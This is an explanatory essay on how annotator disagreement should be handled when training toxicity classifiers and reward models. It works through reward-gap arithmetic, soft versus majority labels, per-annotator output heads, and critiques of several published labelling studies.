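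Correcting an unbalanced panel doesn't help here, because the panel already matches the population. The group is a tenth of the panel, and to change the result of a large vote, each member would need more than 4.5 times the weight of anyone outside it. That would give the group over a third of the total weight.

One argument for doing this is that affected people may know things that others don't. Munir and colleagues cite a study of simplified texts by Säuberli, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) as evidence that experts often overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities understand. Whether someone understands a text can be checked, in this case by asking the intended readers. The review also reports that people within a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may consider them representative. Knowing the place may help people recognise a caricature,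 but whether the caricature is harmful is partly a question of values.

A second argument is that the people targeted by abuse have more at stake than most other voters. A small group with a distinct view can also be outvoted every time, like the lone dissenter in the first imaginary dataset. Counting votes equally is easier to defend when everyone can expect to be on the winning side some of the time.

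The main difficulty is deciding who is affected. A filter that removes a comment also affects its author and the people who wanted to read it. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so giving a few of them extra weight may amplify views that most of the group rejects. *D3CODE* does not advocate treating any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's. In the example above, the verdict changes at a weight of 4.5, so whoever sets the weight can determine the result.

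A project can avoid some of this by asking separately how something affects people and whether it should be allowed. Whether a comment hurts the people it targets is mostly for them to say, and there is little reason to let others outvote them. Whether a platform should remove it also depends on the interests of its author and readers. Similarly, teenagers know best how it feels to have a parent read their messages, and their answers should be recorded separately. Those answers don't settle whether a worried parent may read the messages, and a project that gives teenagers extra votes on that question has to justify how many.

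## What models learn from hard labels, soft labels and individual votes

An outvoted annotator can influence a model only if their vote reaches the training data in some form. A project that has kept its individual votes can train on the winning labels, which leave out the minority votes, or it can include those votes by training on the vote shares or on each person's votes separately.

### How a 3-2 vote becomes a reward gap

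Take the two chatbot answers to a worried parent, one suggesting a talk with the teenager and the other explaining how to install monitoring software. Suppose three of five annotators prefer the suggestion to talk. Developers usually connect a reward model's scores to such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer:

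P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the reward gap, meaning the score of the suggestion to talk minus the score of the software instructions. A gap of 0 gives each answer an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the suggestion to talk a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives higher probability to the votes people cast. With all five votes, the loss is:

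L = −3 ln P − 2 ln(1 − P)

Raising d lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects balance when 3(1 − P) = 2P, which gives P = 0.6. The corresponding gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

If the project keeps only the majority label, the loss is −ln P. This loss always falls as the gap d rises, and P never quite reaches 1, so training pushes d upward without limit. Only the two dissenting votes kept d at 0.41, and without them the model learns the same thing from a 3-2 vote as from a 5-0 vote.

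| Votes | Best gap, all votes | Best gap, majority label | Initial push, all votes | Initial push, majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2 | 0.41 | no limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4-1 | 1.39 | no limit | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5-0 | no limit | no limit | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The "initial push" is how steeply the loss falls as the score gap d rises, when the two answers start with equal scores. It matters because developers normally stop training long before the gap becomes very large. Training on all the votes gives a unanimous pair five times the initial push of a 3-2 pair, whereas training on majority labels gives every pair the same push.

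A model learns from many similar pairs and usually can't give each one its own gap, so it also learns the exaggerated agreement that majority voting produces. If opinion on every pair is divided 60-40, a model trained on individual votes learns a gap of about 0.41, even if the project keeps only one randomly chosen vote per pair. A model trained on majority labels learns a gap of 0.77 with panels of five and 2.5 with panels of 51.

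### Separate votes and soft labels

A project can keep all its votes by entering each one as a separate training example or by using the vote shares as a soft label. These amount to the same thing:

−Σᵥ ln p(yᵥ) = −Σₖ nₖ ln pₖ = n × (−Σₖ sₖ ln pₖ)

Here yᵥ is the label chosen in vote v, nₖ is the number of votes for label k, n is the number of votes on the item, and sₖ is label k's share of them. The left side is the loss from separate votes, and the bracketed expression on the right is the cross-entropy loss from the soft label. For a 3-1-1 vote, the loss from separate votes is five times the soft-label loss, so the same predictions minimize both.

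The factor n is the same for every item only if every item has the same number of votes. Tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus have between three and eight votes, so entering the votes separately would give some tweets nearly three times the weight of others. Dividing each vote's loss by n gives every tweet the same weight. He and Schonlau's replication strategy, which enters a text once with each of its two codes, is therefore equivalent to soft-label training.

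The equivalence holds only while the model doesn't know who cast each vote.

### Five ways to combine toxicity ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these options using chatbots. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. The ratings covered 1,761 items, with an average of 3.1 raters each. For toxicity, raters said on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that an answer was toxic.

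The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models, all versions with few or no safety restrictions. This method applies the loss described above directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. A gap of 0.41 then means that training has multiplied the likelihood of the preferred answer, relative to the other answer, by 1.5. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

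| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each item, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each item | −0.146 |
| Full consensus: only items with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

In the study by Ali and colleagues, averaging the ratings for each item worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, and they call the two comparable. Yet averaging leaves one label per item and hides disagreement completely, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3. This makes it hard to accept, as it stands, their conclusion that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment.

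Majority voting may have done poorly because of how the study applied it. The rule took the most common rating and broke ties at random, so it was a plurality rule. When an item has two raters, any disagreement is a tie. Three raters choosing at random on a five-point scale would all give different ratings, and so tie, 48 per cent of the time. Real raters would tie less often, but many of the "majority" labels were probably one rater's answer picked at random. That would explain why majority voting scored so close to using one rater. A panel of 15 choosing between two labels might have given a different result.

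Another problem is the number of training examples, which the paper doesn't report for each method. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of items, so full consensus would have kept only about 260 of the 1,761. The loss may have been greater, because each training example compares a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one. If both needed unanimous ratings, and unanimity on one were independent of unanimity on the other, only about 2 per cent of possible pairs would remain. A model that trains on so little data will hardly change, whatever the quality of the labels.

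Training on one randomly chosen rating per item doesn't exaggerate agreement, because that rating favours each side as often, on average, as the full set does. Its weaker result is more likely to come from having fewer and noisier examples than from leaving out minority views. Under the reward-gap calculation, dissenting votes should make a model change less on disputed pairs, yet the models trained on every rating changed most. Having three times as many labels could easily outweigh the effect of dissent, especially if each model made the same number of passes through its data.

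Data size doesn't explain everything, because averaging and majority voting both start from one label per item and averaging did better. An average uses every rating to place an answer on the scale, so one odd rating affects it less than a random tie-break would. This is a good reason to use all the ratings, but it would apply equally if every disagreement were a mistake. A test of whether preserving disagreement helps would need to train with each method on the same number of pairs for the same number of steps.

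The same difficulty affects the study's comparison of rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale, but the two-point version also dropped every neutral rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the 0.084 between keeping every rating and majority voting.

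The toxicity score measures how far the chatbots moved towards one standard. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85 per cent of the time, which suggests the scores are reliable in obvious cases. But when raters are evenly divided over whether an answer is toxic, a chatbot that reflects their views won't necessarily get the lowest score. The experiment shows which training data made these chatbots less toxic by that standard, but it gives little evidence of how well any of them represented the raters.

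### A separate output for each annotator

A model trained on votes linked to individual annotators can learn things that vote shares don't show. Suppose two nearly identical cases about a teenager's messages go to different panels, and one panel happens to have three safety-minded annotators while the other has three privacy-minded ones. The majority labels will contradict each other even though every annotator has been consistent. With only those labels, the contradiction looks like noise, but if the training data also identifies who voted, the model can learn both positions.

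Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested this idea on seven yes/no tasks. One task detected hate speech in 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 annotators, and the other six each detected one emotion in Reddit comments. Their most successful design used a language model shared by all the annotators, with a small separate output layer for each. To produce a single label, the model predicted every annotator's vote and took the majority.

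On Gab, this model had an F1 score of 59.5 against the real majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on those labels. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. The model with separate outputs was correct on 59 per cent of the posts it flagged, compared with 50 per cent for the other model, but it found only 60 per cent of the hateful posts, compared with 69 per cent. A platform worried mainly about missed abuse might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

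With all 82 annotators, a model with a separate output for each annotator did better on two emotions and worse on four. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 comments, which left little data for training their outputs. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, separate outputs did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores from repeated runs still largely overlapped. The paper's summary is generous in describing the method's performance as the same or better on all seven tasks, since it scored four points lower on fear with all the annotators.

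Davani and colleagues also measured how well the Gab model predicted each annotator's own votes, and it scored 63.2. They didn't test the majority-label model this way, so the paper lacks the comparison that matters most for preserving individual views.

The method was more clearly useful for predicting disagreement. Variation among the predicted votes matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, with one exception among the emotion results. A project could use this variation to flag new items for review before anyone has voted on them. Training on Gab took about 22 minutes with the method and 20 without it, while training a completely separate model for each annotator took 158.

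### Why disputed posts score badly

Muhumuza and colleagues compared hard labels, soft labels and separate outputs for individual annotators on HateXplain, using BERT, an older and fairly small language model. They created one output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, then averaged the 106 predictions. The dataset's makers had already excluded posts with three different labels, so every disputed post had a two-to-one vote.

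| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Soft labels didn't significantly improve accuracy on any group of disputed posts. With separate outputs, the model made more mistakes but was less confident in them. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and projects should instead change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graduated scale of harm.

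The study doesn't explicitly say how it scored disputed posts, but its figures fit a comparison with the majority label. Under that scoring, a prediction that matches the outvoted annotator counts as an error, just like one that matches nobody. The hard-label model matched the majority on 57.9 per cent of disputed posts and the outvoted annotator on 29.1 per cent, so the remaining 13 per cent would be labels that nobody chose. The paper says that roughly 70 per cent of predictions matched the majority, which seems to include that 13 per cent.

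Even a model that knows exactly what people think would do badly on this test. Suppose there are two labels, and a share p of the population favours the more popular one. If three randomly chosen people split two to one, the chance that the popular label won is:

3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

If opinion on every post is divided 65-35, a model that always names the more popular label will score 65 per cent on disputed posts. It will score 86.5 per cent on unanimous posts, because three people are much more likely to agree on the popular label than on the other one. The gap of about 21.5 percentage points is close to the hard-label model's 22, so a gap of this size can come from small test panels, with no fault in the model. This doesn't show that the models had learned public opinion, because HateXplain has three labels and its posts vary.

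Soft labels were also unlikely to improve accuracy on this test. A two-to-one vote gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33, and the larger share belongs to the majority label. If both models learn their training data well, they will predict the same label and be equally accurate. They should differ in their confidence, and they did. The soft-label model averaged 64.8 per cent confidence in its boundary errors, about what a two-to-one vote would justify.

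The hard-label model seems overconfident. It was right on only 59.5 per cent of posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, and its confidence averaged 71 per cent even when it was wrong. The lower confidence of the model with separate outputs is harder to interpret, because averaging the predictions of people who disagree automatically reduces confidence. The researchers acknowledge that averaging can also hide minority views that individual outputs have learned. Most of the 106 annotators had never seen any given test post, so the average represented a much larger panel than the three people whose votes decided the correct answer.

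### Grouping annotators who agree

Separate outputs work less well for annotators who have labelled only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* reduces this problem by grouping annotators with similar judgements. The method measures how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items they both labelled, sorts everyone into clusters, usually three, and trains a model on each cluster's labels. A vote across the clusters decides the final label.

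Giving each cluster one vote can overturn a majority of annotators. Suppose three of five annotators think that reading the teenager's messages is acceptable, and they form one cluster. The other two consider it unacceptable but disagree about other things, so each forms a separate cluster. "Unacceptable" then wins by two clusters to one. The method can give minorities more say, but the study tested it against ordinary majority labels, so any such reversal would count as an error.

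The experiments cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. On hate speech, a shared model with separate outputs had an average macro F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. (Macro F1 is the F1 score calculated for each label and then averaged.) The figures were 54.1 and 42.7 for sentiment, and 49.2 and 45.1 for emotion. Only 15 of the 40 datasets have reported results for clustering. In most of the others, the same few people had labelled every item, and each person became their own cluster.

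Some of the majority-label models seem to have learned almost nothing, which inflates these averages. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, 55 per cent of items are negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would get a macro F1 of about 23.7. The majority-label model got 23.5. For Mozambican Portuguese, always answering "neutral" would score 26.5, which is the reported score. The Yoruba sentiment model is listed at 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another, and always answering "neutral" would score 21.9.

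The English hate-speech result comes from the Gab posts that Davani and colleagues used. The majority-label model scored 47.4 on them, about what a model would get by never flagging anything, while the best clustered model scored 73.6. But the majority-label model in the 2021 study reached a macro F1 of roughly 76 on the same collection, converted from the study's published figures. The two studies used different language models and test splits, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the clustered model would have had little or no advantage over a competent majority-label model.

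Gains were usually smaller where the majority-label model had clearly learned the task. With clusters and separate outputs, scores on hate speech rose by 0.3 points in Igbo and 0.9 in Amharic, but by 7.3 in Oromo. Clustering may well help on some datasets, particularly those with many occasional annotators, but the average gains overstate how much.

Some test labels also depend on a default for ties. In five of the African hate-speech datasets, "hate" took priority when four annotators split two against two. A model could correctly predict an even split between "hate" and "neutral" and still be marked wrong for choosing "neutral".

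### How the test picks the winner

*Learning Moral Diversity* is unusual in testing its models against both individual and combined labels. Its data, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, cover 35,108 tweets and 23 annotators. The simplest version of its model learns a few numbers for each annotator and adds them to the shared scores for the labels. For example, if the shared scores make "expresses loyalty" and "does not" equally likely, the model might add 1 to the loyalty score for an annotator who uses that label freely, raising its probability from 50 to 73 per cent. A more flexible version learns a full set of weights for each annotator, so it can also capture how that person responds to particular kinds of text.

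An ordinary model scored a macro F1 of 62.6 when predicting individual votes, compared with 66.8 for the simple version and 72.8 for the flexible version. The flexible version gained most on purity and authority, two of the three concerns on which annotators agreed least. But the simple version worked about as well when its learned numbers were replaced with how often each annotator had used each label in the past. Much of the simple version's gain may therefore come from information about how often people use a label rather than why they use it.

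The ranking changed when the test used combined labels. The simple version did about as well as a model trained directly on those labels, but the flexible version, which had done better on individual votes, did substantially worse. To get a combined prediction, the researchers averaged the predicted votes of all 23 annotators, including people who had never labelled tweets on that topic. They attribute the flexible version's lower score to the noise this added.

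This can happen even when every model learns perfectly. Suppose, for example, that five annotators judge 100 cases of parental monitoring. Three always answer "acceptable" and two always answer "unacceptable". A hard-label model gives "acceptable" a probability of 99 per cent in every case, and a soft-label model gives it 60 per cent. A model with a separate output for each annotator gives that annotator's usual answer 99 per cent, and averages the five outputs to make a single prediction. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that counts as correct, so lower is better.

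| Test | Hard labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Log loss against the majority label | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy on each annotator's vote | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Log loss on each annotator's vote | 1.85 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Log loss on votes from new people, divided 60-40 | 1.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Accuracy against the majority label can't distinguish between the three models. Log loss against the same label favours the model trained on hard labels, because it penalises the other two for predicting disagreement. When the models are scored against the annotators' own votes, the model with separate outputs does best and the hard-label model does worst.

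The right test depends on what the model is for. If a filter must apply the panel's majority verdict, the majority label is a fair target. If the model is meant to warn reviewers that people are likely to disagree, its probabilities should match the vote shares, preferably from panels much larger than three. If the goal is to predict how particular annotators would judge new cases, it makes sense to test on individual votes.

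Most people affected by a model never labelled anything for it. A model with a separate output for each annotator has none for a parent or teenager outside the project, so it has to use an average. In the example, it then does no better than a model trained on soft labels. A project that wants to represent a wider public therefore needs to test its model on people whose votes it kept out of training, as well as on new items.
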